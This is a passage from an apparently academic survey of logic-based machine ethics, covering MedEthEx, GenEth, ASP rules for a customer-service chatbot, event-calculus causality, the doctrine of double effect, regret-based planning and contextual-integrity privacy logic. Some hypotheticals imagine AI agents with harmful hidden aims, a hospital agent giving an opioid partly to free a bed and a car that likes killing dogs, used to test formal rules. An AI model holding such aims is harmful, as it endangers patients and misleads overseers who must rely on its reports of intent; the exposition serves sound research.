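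In their survey, Dyoub and colleagues describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duties. But Anderson and colleagues rejected weights as not expressive enough, and two training cases show that no positive weights can fit both. Let h, b and a be the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy. Case 1 requires 3a > 4h + 4b. Case 3 requires 2h + 2b > 2a, and therefore 4h + 4b > 4a. Together they require 3a > 4a, which is impossible when a is positive. The clauses fit both cases because clause 1 sets a threshold for autonomy that no amount of harm can offset.

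### Reminding a patient and notifying a doctor

MedEthEx leaves the decision to a health worker, but the Andersons' next system, EthEl, decides when to remind a patient to take a medication and when to notify a doctor that he hasn't taken it. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* describes a small humanoid robot, Nao, that uses the principle the Andersons learned for this task. The doctor enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. She also enters the drug's greatest benefit and how long it would take to lose that benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how far each action satisfies the three duties, and it recalculates as time passes.

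The robot reminds the patient once the rule ranks reminding above waiting. It emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit. If the patient skips a drug that would only make him slightly more comfortable, the robot does not email the doctor.

The robot's principle is to challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would lose a large benefit. MedEthEx's rule also requires that the refusal not be fully autonomous. Under MedEthEx's rule, the health worker would accept the religious patient's refusal even if he will die, while the robot would keep reminding him and then notify the doctor. Reminders and emails do not force treatment on anyone, which is an argument for the looser rule. However, "challenge" refers to different acts in the two rules, so moving a learned rule from one system to the other would change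 what it permits.

### Learning the duties as well

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a system that starts without a fixed list of duties and adds them as an ethicist enters cases. Their main example is a car that may take control from its driver:

1. The driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the new lane is clear. The ethicist says that the car should not take over. For collisions, lane-keeping and the driver's autonomy, the difference is (0, 0, 2), and the negative example is (0, 0, −2).
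2. GenEth starts with a rule whose lower bounds, (−2, −2, −2), let both examples through. It raises the bounds until the negative one fails. The result is Δautonomy ≥ −1.
3. In the next case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. The difference is (0, 2, −2), which the old rule rejects, and the negative example (0, −2, 2) passes.
4. GenEth starts again and raises the bounds, but this time one clause cannot cover both positive examples. It adds a second, which gives "Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or Δlane ≥ 1".

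If an ethicist enters two cases with the same scores but opposite answers, GenEth reports a contradiction. She must then change an answer, widen a scale or add a duty that distinguishes the cases. Resolving the contradiction is useful even if nobody runs the rule, because it makes people state how they think the cases differ.

After six cases, the driving rule has five clauses. One of them makes an action preferable if it does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever else happens. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and taking control would mean steering back. That clause makes taking control preferable, but another makes leaving the driver alone preferable because it prevents harm to a person. The rule therefore makes each action preferable to the other. The method guarantees only that the rule is consistent with its six training cases, and Anderson and Anderson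 expect further cases to refine it.

They tested GenEth on 28 questions from four areas: medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered each question, and 123 of the 140 answers (88%) agreed with the system. But the system had trained on 60% of the cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without her, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%). A majority of the five never disagreed with the system on any question. Treatment refusals, the subject of MedEthEx, produced the most disagreement.

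### A company's code of conduct

Codes of conduct for customer service contain open-textured terms such as "honesty" and "fidelity". *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) proposes a chatbot that uses ASP to apply the rules it has and ILP to learn the missing ones. A trainer types in customers' questions and possible answers, and labels each answer as unethical or not.

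In the first example, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. The program learns:

`unethical(X) :- answer(X).`

Every answer is now unethical. The trainer then enters an acceptable answer that has evidence behind it, and the program narrows the rule:

`unethical(X) :- answer(X), not_support_evidence(X).`

The third answer tells customers that they will get fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief. The trainer labels it unethical. The fourth exploits emotions without spreading a false belief, and the trainer accepts it. The program now adds:

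`unethical(X) :- answer(X), spread_false_belief(X).`

These rules are easy to read, but they replace "honest" with terms that someone still has to apply. In the experiment, a person supplied the fact that an answer had no evidence behind it. Designers could now give that job to a language model.

A later prototype monitors a chat between a company and its customers. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, in *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, give it this learned rule against manipulating customers with irrelevant slogans:

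`unethical(X) :- sensitive_slogan(X), not relevant(X), answer(X).`

A customer asks about the features of a product, and the company's agent replies that it is environmentally friendly. The program lists that phrase as a sensitive slogan. It has no information about whether the slogan is relevant, so `not relevant` holds and the program reports the answer as unethical. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the program no longer reports the answer as unethical. Many people would say that environmental friendliness is one of a product's features, so the answer was relevant from the start. The word "relevant" is as open-textured as "honest", yet the program here treats every sensitive slogan as unethical unless it is labelled relevant.

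The evaluation was limited. The 2019 experiment used a small set of invented examples. Dyoub and colleagues tested the later prototype on a small set of similar examples and did not measure an error rate. The prototype's translator from English to logic handled only simple sentences with a small vocabulary. The researchers named the lack of data as a main obstacle and set up a website where people could contribute real or invented customer service experiences.

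### Who decides the scores

MedEthEx learned from four cases, but people had already decided that three duties matter, how to score them and which refusals are fully autonomous. A man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons gets a higher autonomy score than one who has resigned himself to a disfiguring growth. Philosophers could argue at length about that difference, and most of the decision has been made once the scores are assigned.

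Some of the scores are doubtful. In case 1, trying again scores +2 for preventing the patient's death, which assumes that a second conversation would probably overcome his long-held beliefs. Whether a weighted sum is enough also depends on the size of the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 instead of 2, a weighted sum would give the right answer in all 18 cases, with weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy.

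The answers also come from very few people, and their agreement does not show that they are right. Anderson and colleagues mention medicine's recent shift from a paternalistic model to one that gives patients a more active role. A program trained on the earlier consensus would probably have learned to press patients harder, and it would have scored well when tested for agreement with the experts of its time.

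### Hooker and Kim's objection

Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that machine ethics should not depend on intuitions at all, because an intuition is not an argument and experiments suggest that morally irrelevant details can change people's intuitions. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions seem no better than other people's. They admit that their evidence for this is indirect, since the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also find it odd to build machines to avoid human error and then train them on human intuitions.

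One of their examples is a patient who skips a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable. The scores for harm, benefit and autonomy are (0, 1, −2) if the system notifies the overseer and (0, −1, 2) if it doesn't. The Andersons think the system should not notify. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying does not violate autonomy, because it does not interfere with anything the patient plans to do. He may prefer that the overseer not know, but they don't count a preference as a plan. If notification led to a loss of privileges that he meant to use, the system would need his informed consent in advance.

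This is a clearer account of autonomy, but it is too narrow for an intermediary agent. An agent that tells a patient's employer about her diagnosis might not interfere with any of her plans, but most people would still think it had wronged her. To decide whether the definition omits something important, we have to rely on the kind of intuition Hooker and Kim wanted to avoid.

They also object to scoring autonomy on a scale. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand people by sending an innocent manager to prison. They say the system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this, although −2 would be enough if only one person benefited. This would be a strong objection to a weighted sum, but it is weaker against MedEthEx, whose first clause protects a fully autonomous refusal however large the benefit. The example does expose a gap in MedEthEx, which has a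 single patient and whose scores do not record who gains and who loses. An agent that acts between a user, a third party and an absent colleague would need separate duties to each of them.

Anderson and Anderson respond to worries about intuition by holding that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expect agreement in many areas where people will use such machines, since we are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Hooker and Kim object that a machine may have to choose anyway, and that not choosing is also a choice. A reminder robot that does nothing because experts disagree has in effect decided not to notify the doctor. The Andersons' limit is still sensible, but it needs an agreed fallback, as does the intensive-care robots' rule of stopping to ask.

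### Writing rules or learning them

A designer who already knew MedEthEx's rule could write it in ASP in three lines:

```
accept    :- not try_again.
try_again :- not fully_autonomous, harm.
try_again :- not fully_autonomous, large_benefit.
```

Learning the rules therefore saves little typing, but it helps when ethicists can judge particular cases and can't state the rule they are following. Most of the effort then goes into choosing and scoring the cases. Dyoub and colleagues argue that it is hard for experts to write detailed rules for every situation in advance, and that ILP needs far fewer examples than statistical learning.

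A learned rule also covers cases that nobody has considered, which is both its main advantage and its main risk. On MedEthEx's scale, three duties allow 729 combinations of differences and five would allow 59,049, although only a few of the 729 can occur in its dilemma. Four well-chosen examples were enough for the 18 refusals, but six were not enough for driving. When a hand-written code has no rule for a situation, the agent can report this and ask someone. GenEth's learned rule does give an answer about the swerving driver, but that answer depends on which of the two actions the program checks first.

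Both kinds of rule are easier to inspect than a neural network. Dyoub and colleagues cite an experiment in which people failed to learn a concept from data but could apply the definition that an ILP system had learned from the same data. In GenEth, an ethicist can also trace each clause back to the cases behind it, which few hand-written codes allow. But a readable clause can still be arbitrary. Anderson and colleagues note that other sets of clauses would fit the same cases, and that their algorithm favours those that restrict the fewest duties. This bias has no ethical justification, so people need to review a learned rule before an agent uses it. A solver could help by searching for scores at which the rule makes each action preferable to the other, and this search would have found the case of the swerving driver.

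## Causes, intentions and side effects

A rule against delaying a patient's medication doesn't specify when the intensive-care robot R2 has caused a delay. Other rules depend on causes too. A duty to prevent harm applies only if some action would prevent it, and a ban on using people as a means applies only if what happens to them helps to achieve the agent's goal. An agent has to work out these causal relations before it can apply the rules.

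Many programs skip the step of working out what an action actually caused. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) use the trolley problem to show what goes wrong. In this problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Some programs list the death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it much like shooting someone. Others compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots the person on the side track before the trolley arrives, these programs attribute the death to whoever pulled the lever. Sarmiento and colleagues would give the lever a single effect, on the movement of the trolley, and have the program derive any further effects.

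### The event calculus

To derive the rest, the program needs a description of how the world changes. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced the event calculus for this purpose in 1986. It describes the world with events, which happen at a particular time, and fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as whether a drug is in stock. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, write it in ASP. Slightly simplified, the main rules are:

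```
holds(F, T+1) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, F).
holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not clipped(F, T).
clipped(F, T) :- occurs(E, T), effect(E, neg(F)).
```

A fluent holds at the next moment if an event brings it about, or if it holds now and no event ends it. The second condition makes persistence the default. If the medication is in stock at eight, the program concludes that it is still in stock at nine unless someone has taken it. Without this default, designers would have to list everything that each action leaves unchanged.

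Persistence can also cause errors. If a designer forgets to add that a painkiller wears off, the program models the drug as staying in the patient's blood forever. The program also applies negation as failure to fluents, so it treats any fluent it cannot derive as false.

Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which happen as soon as their preconditions hold, whereas an action also needs an agent to perform it. Once the trolley reaches a section of track where someone is standing, the crash follows without any further decision. The program can therefore trace a chain from an action through fluents and automatic events to a death, even though it contains no rule that the action kills.

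### Causing, preventing and enabling

In this model, an event causes a fluent if it brings the fluent about, and a fluent causes an event if the event occurs and the fluent is one of its preconditions. This definition applies even if the outcome would have happened anyway. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own. Her throw counts as the cause in the event calculus, although it would fail a simple "but for" test because the bottle would have broken without it.

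Prevention requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. One event prevents a second if it ends a fluent (a condition that can change over time) that the second event depended on, all the second event's other preconditions were in place, and the second event did not occur. A nurse who takes a drug off a trolley prevents an overdose only if everything else needed for the overdose was in place.

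*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) adds further distinctions for omissions and other people's decisions. An agent omits an action only if the action was possible and the agent did not perform it. If having the drug in stock is a precondition for giving it, R2 cannot omit to give it when the pharmacy has run out. If the drug is in stock and R2 stays in its dock, the omission counts as a cause of the patient's continuing pain.

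An event can cause or prevent only automatic events. When the next step is someone's decision, the event *enables* or *excludes* that decision. If John tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John enables Pat's action and Pat causes the harm. Ganascia's 2007 programs lacked this distinction and listed murder as a consequence of telling the truth. The distinction matters whenever an intermediary agent answers a question, because the agent rarely controls what people do with the answer.

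Someone who enables harm can still deserve blame, for example by knowingly giving a cocktail to an alcoholic. Berreby and colleagues therefore run alternative versions of the scenario to answer four further questions. Would the outcome have happened if the agent had acted differently? Could anything else have led to it? Could anyone have avoided it if the agent had not produced it? Did the agent make it unavoidable?

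Sometimes either of two events would be enough to bring about an outcome. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, two factories discharge waste into a lake, and either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. Sarmiento and colleagues use the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. If the factories discharge at the same time, both discharges are causes. If one factory discharges hours earlier, only its discharge is a cause, because the harm is already under way when the other arrives. They translated their version of the test into ASP and proved that the program derives exactly the causal relations in their definition.

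### Changing the values and keeping the facts

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide an ethical decision among four models:

- The action model simulates what happens after each action.
- The causal model traces which events led to which.
- The model of the Good determines which events are good or bad, and how much they count.
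- The model of the Right uses the causal trace, and if necessary the values, to decide which actions are permissible.

In their test case, a doctor chooses among three experimental treatments for a harrowing disease. For every hundred patients, the results are:

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Died | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Total if helpfulness is good | −5 | 5 | 20 |
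| Total if respecting the right to life is good | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Thirty of the patients whom Gamma cures survive only because they receive organs from the thirty who died.

Act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the best total, permits Gamma if the doctor values helpfulness and Alpha if the doctor values respect for the right to life. The theory of the Right and the causal model are the same in both runs, so the difference must come from the theory of the Good. The main advantage of separate models is that two people who disagree about a verdict can change one part at a time to find out where they differ. Designers can also reuse the ethical rules in a new situation. Berreby and colleagues contrast this separation with an earlier trolley program by Pereira and Saptawijaya, in which the description of each case already labelled the killing as intentional or unintentional.

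However, the separation is incomplete. The totals in the last row are so high because the framework counts an event as good in relation to a right if it affects people without violating that right. Alpha therefore gets 65 points for leaving 65 patients ill, but only because the designers represented "no change" as an event. Without that event, the last row would be −5, 5 and 20, and act utilitarianism would permit Gamma under both theories. A choice about how to describe the facts has therefore reversed the verdict, even though Berreby and colleagues call the model that contains it ethics-free.

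Some of the theories are also very strict. The ban on killing forbids all three treatments, since each causes deaths. The rule for Kant's principle against using people merely as a means forbids any action that affects someone in a way that was not its aim, so it counts every side effect on a person as using that person.

### The doctrine of double effect

The distinction between a means and a side effect is central to the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It permits an action with a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold:

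1. The action itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The good effect does not come about by means of the bad one.
3. The agent intends only the good effect and merely foresees the bad one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Suppose a hospital agent can give a patient in severe pain an opioid that also slows her breathing. In the event calculus, the facts could be:

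```
effect(give, opioid).
prec(opioid, slow).       effect(slow, shallow_breathing).
prec(opioid, relieve).    effect(relieve, comfort).
```

`slow` and `relieve` are automatic events. The agent gives the drug at time 0, the opioid is in her blood at time 1, and both events then occur. Say that the relief has a value of 3 and the slowed breathing a value of −2.

The condition about means becomes this rule, in which `cons` means that one event is a consequence of another:

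`imp(A) :- cons(A, E1), bad(E1), cons(E1, E2), good(E2).`

An action is impermissible if it causes something bad that in turn causes something good. The opioid causes both the slowed breathing and the relief, and neither causes the other, so this rule does not forbid giving it. The only direct effect of giving the drug is to put opioid in the patient's blood, which is not bad in itself. The total is +1, so the agent may give the drug.

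Now suppose that the drug does nothing for pain directly. It slows her breathing until she loses consciousness, and she stops suffering only for that reason. One fact changes:

`prec(shallow_breathing, relieve).`

This line replaces `prec(opioid, relieve)`. The chain now runs from the drug to the slowed breathing to the relief, so the rule forbids the action. The total is still +1, so act utilitarianism would not distinguish the two cases.

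If a designer took a shortcut and listed `shallow_breathing` as a direct effect of `give`, they would get the wrong answer in the ordinary case. The action itself would count as bad, so the agent would have to leave her in pain however small the risk.

How the designer describes the benefit also matters. In the 2017 framework, the rules count only what an action causes. If the designer encodes relief as an attack of pain that doesn't happen, the drug causes no good event, so the total is −2 and the program forbids even the ordinary painkiller. The 2015 version has separate rules for prevention. In the trolley test, it permits diverting the trolley but forbids pushing an onlooker in front of it, because in Berreby and colleagues' solver output, the crash that kills the onlooker prevents the crash that would kill the five. But that version compares good and bad effects only by the number of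 people involved, so it would count a patient's death as proportionate to the relief of her headache.

### Two ways to represent intention

Neither of these ASP programs represents what the agent intends. Berreby and colleagues equate intending an event with using it as a means, so one rule covers both conditions. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) treats the two separately. Its logic has an intention operator, where I(a, t, φ) means that agent a intends φ at time t. The agent must intend at least one good effect and no bad ones, and a separate test checks whether the harm is a means.

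Some researchers argue that ordinary logic programs handle mental states such as knowledge and intention badly. Suppose Moe owns a knife, and a detective knows that the knife's owner is the killer but doesn't know that the killer is Moe. A logic that treats knowledge as an ordinary relation can replace "the knife's owner" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective does know this, which is a contradiction. The same problem arises with intentions. A nurse may intend to give the drug in the tray without intending to give the wrong drug, even if the drug in the tray is the wrong one.

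Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested two trolley cases in which saving two people would result in one death. Diverting the trolley met all their conditions, but pushing someone in front of it did not. Each death counted as −1, and the net benefit had to exceed 0.5. They described the cases with 39 and 38 formulas, respectively. Simulating the events took between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds, and checking the remaining conditions took about another second for both cases together.

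Pushing failed only the test for means, so the two conditions about intention made no difference to the verdicts. The agent's intention to save the two people came from an obligation the designers had written in, and nothing led it to intend the third person's death. The simpler ASP treatment works equally well on these cases.

The operator does matter when an agent wants a harm that its plan doesn't need. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe two self-driving cars, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Each car must hit either a dog or a person. Both hit the dog, but only the car without that preference satisfies the doctrine. A hospital agent might likewise give the opioid partly because it wants the patient to die and free a bed. Her death isn't a means to relieving her pain, so the ASP rule would not forbid the dose.

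Their test for means doesn't work well in the hospital case, though. The test removes every statement about the people and things involved in the harm, then checks whether the benefit still follows. Without the statements about the third person, it no longer follows that pushing him stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means. But in the hospital the same patient suffers the harm and gets the benefit. Removing the statements about her also removes her relief, so the test would count even the ordinary painkiller's side effect as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that the definition becomes less intuitive when the two effects share an object, and in medical treatment they nearly always do.

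### Is an agent's intention more than its plan?

It is unclear what an artificial agent's intention would be, apart from the goal and steps of its plan. For a conventional planning program, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat the explicit goal as the program's intention. This seems to make the doctrine of double effect depend on wording, since a designer could change what an agent "intends" by rewriting a line in its settings.

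The content of a plan still affects behaviour. Suppose one agent's goal is the patient's comfort, and another's is both comfort and slow breathing. Both give her the opioid. If she becomes comfortable and her breathing stays normal, the first agent stops, while the second looks for another way to slow her breathing. This difference is a good reason to check the goal before anyone uses the agent, whether or not the program has anything like a human intention. The difference is a weaker reason to blame the agent, since blame would more naturally fall on whoever wrote the goal.

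It is hard to identify the means in a plan. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest that one effect is a means to another if some step requires the first effect and a later step produces the second. Suppose the agent gives an opioid, starts oxygen because the patient's breathing has slowed, and then adjusts her pillow to make her more comfortable. By this definition, her slowed breathing is a means to her comfort, although the pillow would have helped even if her breathing had not slowed. The definition also needs to require that the later step depend on the earlier one, as it would in a causal trace. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) also define causation and means for sequences of actions, and use the definitions to check whole plans against several principles, including double effect.

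Other systems have no explicit goal to inspect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note that one cannot infer an agent's intentions simply from the values it assigns to outcomes. Most people value winning a million dollars highly but don't intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. If a system reveals only its inputs and outputs, they say, nobody can verify that it follows the doctrine of double effect. The system could report its intentions in words, but people would have to rely on its honesty.

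### When outcomes are uncertain

The programs so far treat the consequences of each action as certain. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their formalisation cannot handle uncertainty, and Sarmiento and colleagues assume that every action has a fixed result. But an opioid may slow a patient's breathing dangerously in one case out of many, and a program that must treat this effect as either certain or impossible misrepresents both the drug and the doctor's reasoning.

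The usual way to handle uncertain outcomes is to choose the action with the highest expected value, as the program JEREMY did. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, object that this puts every outcome on one numerical scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are as bad as a death. They adapt hypothetical retrospection, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's procedure for judging a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards from each possible outcome.

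For each plan and each way it could turn out, the program constructs an argument that the plan was right. An argument for a different plan defeats it, according to a given moral theory, if two things are true:

- The other plan's outcome is better.
- The other plan also had better prospects when the agent made the decision.

For example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. The company would have reason to regret making the beauty product, but not researching the drug, even if the research failed, because research was still the better choice given the odds. The program calculates each plan's probability of ending in justified regret, adds up these probabilities across the moral theories, and chooses the plan with the lowest total. People can rank the theories, which lets a higher theory block objections from a lower one.

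The test case is an old dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. A new supply arrives in 200 minutes. In every ten minutes without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. If Hal goes to Carla's house, there is a 20% chance that someone catches him.

| Moral theories | Chosen plan | Regret |
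|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare and Carla's, equally ranked | take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | wait at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | take the insulin | 0 |
| Both, and a ban on stealing, equally ranked | take the insulin | 0.237 |

The regret in the first row disappears when Hal's welfare ranks above Carla's, so it probably comes from the possibility that Carla dies. Kolker and colleagues suggest instead that it comes from cases where Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway, but their definition makes this unlikely because no other plan gave Hal better prospects.

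The ban on stealing is supposed to be absolute, but it adds only 0.128 to the regret. This matches the chance that Hal survives the first twenty minutes and nobody catches him (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8), so he probably reaches the insulin only about one time in eight. The method counts the theft only in the outcomes where it happens. A ban ranked equally with the other theories therefore works like one more penalty, and people who want it to be absolute have to rank it above them. In another run, the ban allowed stealing with compensation, and Hal left Carla as much money as he could. The regret was 0.147, but that run also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

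Each run took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, with 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The theories they tested also don't record whether a harm is a means to an end. If the two opioids had the same probabilities of relief and harm, those theories would treat them alike. A designer could add a theory that distinguishes them, but it would need the causal trace from the event calculus.

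### How much causal detail to include

The opioid example uses five facts. A program on a real ward would need many more, including the dose, how quickly the drug wears off and which other sedatives the patient has taken. An omission can change the verdict without warning. If the designers don't know that the relief depends on slowed breathing, the program will classify the harm as a side effect and approve it. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of compulsory vaccination, where the ethical question changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes again if most of them belong to one ethnic group. The program can take these facts into account only if someone has included them.

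More detail also requires more computation. *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes that causal predictions take a lot of computation under uncertainty and when other agents are present, and concludes that theories that judge actions by their consequences do badly when resources are limited. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes a trade-off between breadth (how many beings an agent takes into account) and depth (how thoroughly it works out their interactions). A hospital agent with a few seconds to decide could trace one drug's effects on one patient in detail, or make a rougher estimate for the whole ward.

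A detailed causal model works well for giving medication. The agent has few actions, pharmacologists know most of the effects, and the difference between a side effect and a means corresponds to something in the patient's body. The model works much less well for passing on information, because most of the harm depends on what other people decide to do. Almost any answer enables someone to do something, and designers can't list everything a caller might do with a patient's diagnosis. It is much easier for them to write a rule about who may receive the diagnosis, because they don't have to predict what each caller will do with it.

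## Privacy rules for agents that pass on information

If a diagnosis is labelled only "secret" or "public", the clinic nurse and the patient's employer get the same answer. Ranking truth and privacy in a fixed order has the same drawback. A middle label such as "confidential" helps only once somebody specifies who may have confidential information and on what terms.

People also care what happens to information after they have shared it. A patient who tells her psychiatrist about a breakdown hasn't made it public. *The Logic of Privacy*, a popular article about some of the research below, gives the example of a psychiatrist who violates a patient's privacy by telling the personnel department what he heard.

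### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity evaluates flows of information instead of labelling the information itself. As Egelman, in *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity*, summarises it, protecting privacy means ensuring that personal information flows appropriately. This differs from stopping the flow, and also from letting it happen only with the subject's permission. A flow is appropriate if it conforms to the legitimate norms of its social context, such as health care, employment or friendship. Five parameters describe a flow:

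- **Sender:** who passes the information on, and in what role.
- **Recipient:** who gets it, and in what role.
- **Data subject:** whom the information is about.
- **Information type:** for example a diagnosis, an address or a salary.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which the information passes. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, give confidentiality, reciprocity, consent and notice as examples.

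Changing one or two parameters can change the verdict. The last column gives what most people would probably think:

| Sender | Recipient | Subject | Type | Principle | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient's agent | clinic nurse | patient | diagnosis | in confidence | yes |
| patient's agent | employer | patient | diagnosis | on request | no |
| patient's agent | employer | patient | hours of absence | on request | yes |
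| patient's agent | employer | patient | diagnosis | with her consent | yes |
| manager's agent | client | sick colleague | diagnosis | on request | no |

The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, compare telling a doctor about an illness with telling a friend. The doctor must keep the illness confidential but doesn't have to describe his own health in return. Between friends the principle might be reciprocity, since they expect to hear about each other's problems.

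An intermediary agent makes the sender's role harder to specify. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) mention in *Position* that designers treat a language-model agent as the sender without giving it a role in the context. The scheduling agent could take the patient's role when it writes to the clinic and the employee's role when it writes to the employer. If its designers leave the role open, a norm about what employees tell employers might not apply to it.

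### A logic of duty, knowledge and action

In 2005, Vincent Wiegel, Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst published a way to turn privacy rules of this kind into working software agents. Wiegel, in *SophoLab*, his 2007 doctoral thesis, reprints the work with small changes. It uses deontic epistemic action logic, or DEAL, which adds an operator for knowledge to operators for duty and action like those of the intensive-care robots:

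| Operator | Meaning | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| O p | it is obligatory that p | duties, and through them permissions (P) and prohibitions (F) |
| K_x A | x knows that A | what the recipient ends up knowing |
| [y STIT: A] | y sees to it that A | who has to act |

Informing someone is then [y STIT: K_x A], "y sees to it that x knows A". With a deontic operator in front, this becomes a privacy rule. Four of Wiegel's examples, which hold for all people x, y and z, are:

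```
1.  P[x STIT: K_y A(x)]
2.  physician(y, x) → O[y STIT: K_x A(x)]
3.  physician(y, x) ∧ ¬consent(x) → F[y STIT: K_z A(x)]
4.  P[x STIT: A] → P[x STIT: P[y STIT: A]]
```

Anyone may share facts about themselves with anyone else. A physician must tell a patient any fact about the patient's health, and may not tell anyone else without the patient's consent. Anyone who has a right to do something may grant that right to another person.

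Suppose Dr Elby treats a patient, Drostel, who has not consented to any disclosure, and an insurer asks Elby about Drostel's health. When z is the insurer, rule 3 forbids an answer, as intended. But z can be anybody, including Drostel, so rule 3 also forbids Elby to tell Drostel her own diagnosis, while rule 2 requires it. Adding the condition z ≠ x to rule 3 removes the contradiction.

Rule 4 is useful for an intermediary agent because it lets the patient authorise her scheduling agent to speak for her, but it applies to every right that anyone has. In Wiegel's table of roles and rights for a life insurer, the medical underwriter may use an applicant's health data but may not delegate that right. Rule 4 would allow the underwriter to delegate it to a colleague in sales.

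None of these formulas limits what a recipient does with the information later. To limit this, Wiegel takes an idea from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who divides society into spheres such as politics and trade and argues that success in one should not bring power in another. By analogy, an insurer should not use what a patient told her physician to assess her insurance application unless she explicitly consents. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum 2004) also builds on Walzer's spheres.

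In the software, each item of data has a field for its sphere, and each request for data includes the intended use. The program compares the two before it releases anything. It also checks whether the person asking has a suitable role and the right relationship, for example whether Elby is Drostel's physician. The program starts this reasoning only when it receives a request for information or when the data changes in a way that somebody may have a right to hear about.

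The program has to treat parts of a file separately. A life insurance application, for example, contains personal, insurance and medical data. An administrative employee may decide whether to accept the applicant but may not use the health data, while the medical underwriter may use the health data but may not make the decision. If the employee asks for the whole file, the program should withhold the medical part, and the employee presumably has to rely on the underwriter's recommendation.

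Wiegel's most unusual proposal is to make the information a software agent that answers requests about itself. He argues that a human guardian of a file has other interests that may conflict with protecting it, and that one person would find it hard to administer copies on distant networks. The proposal would not stop a recipient from writing down what they read.

The code is also narrower than the formulas. Rule 2 covers any fact about a patient's health, but the example program informs the patient only when a blood-sugar value exceeds 20. When duties conflict, the software can choose between them by the order in which the plans appear, an explicit ranking, or reasoning about the case. The reasoning part is empty in Wiegel's example, so the program uses a fixed order.

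### Norms for sending a message

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006) formalise Nissenbaum's theory more directly. They use temporal logic to express norms for transmitting messages, with operators such as "always", "once" (at some time in the past) and "eventually" (at some time in the future). A norm can therefore depend on earlier consent or require a later notice.

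A positive norm says that someone may send a message *if* a condition holds. A negative norm says that someone may send it *only if* a condition holds. A message has to satisfy at least one positive norm and every negative norm. DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, write the general formula as follows, with slightly different symbols:

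```
always:  send(p1, p2, m) → maysend(p1, p2, m)

maysend(p1, p2, m)  =  (pos1 ∨ pos2 ∨ ...) ∧ (neg1 ∧ neg2 ∧ ...)
```

Here p1 sends message m to p2. Nobody may send a message unless a positive norm covers it. A negative norm has the form "if the message is of this kind, then this condition must hold", so a message of any other kind satisfies it automatically.

For the patient's diagnosis, take one medical norm and one employment norm, with q as the person the message is about:

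```
medical (positive):     treats(p2, q) ∧ diagnosis(m, q) ∧ purpose(m, treatment)
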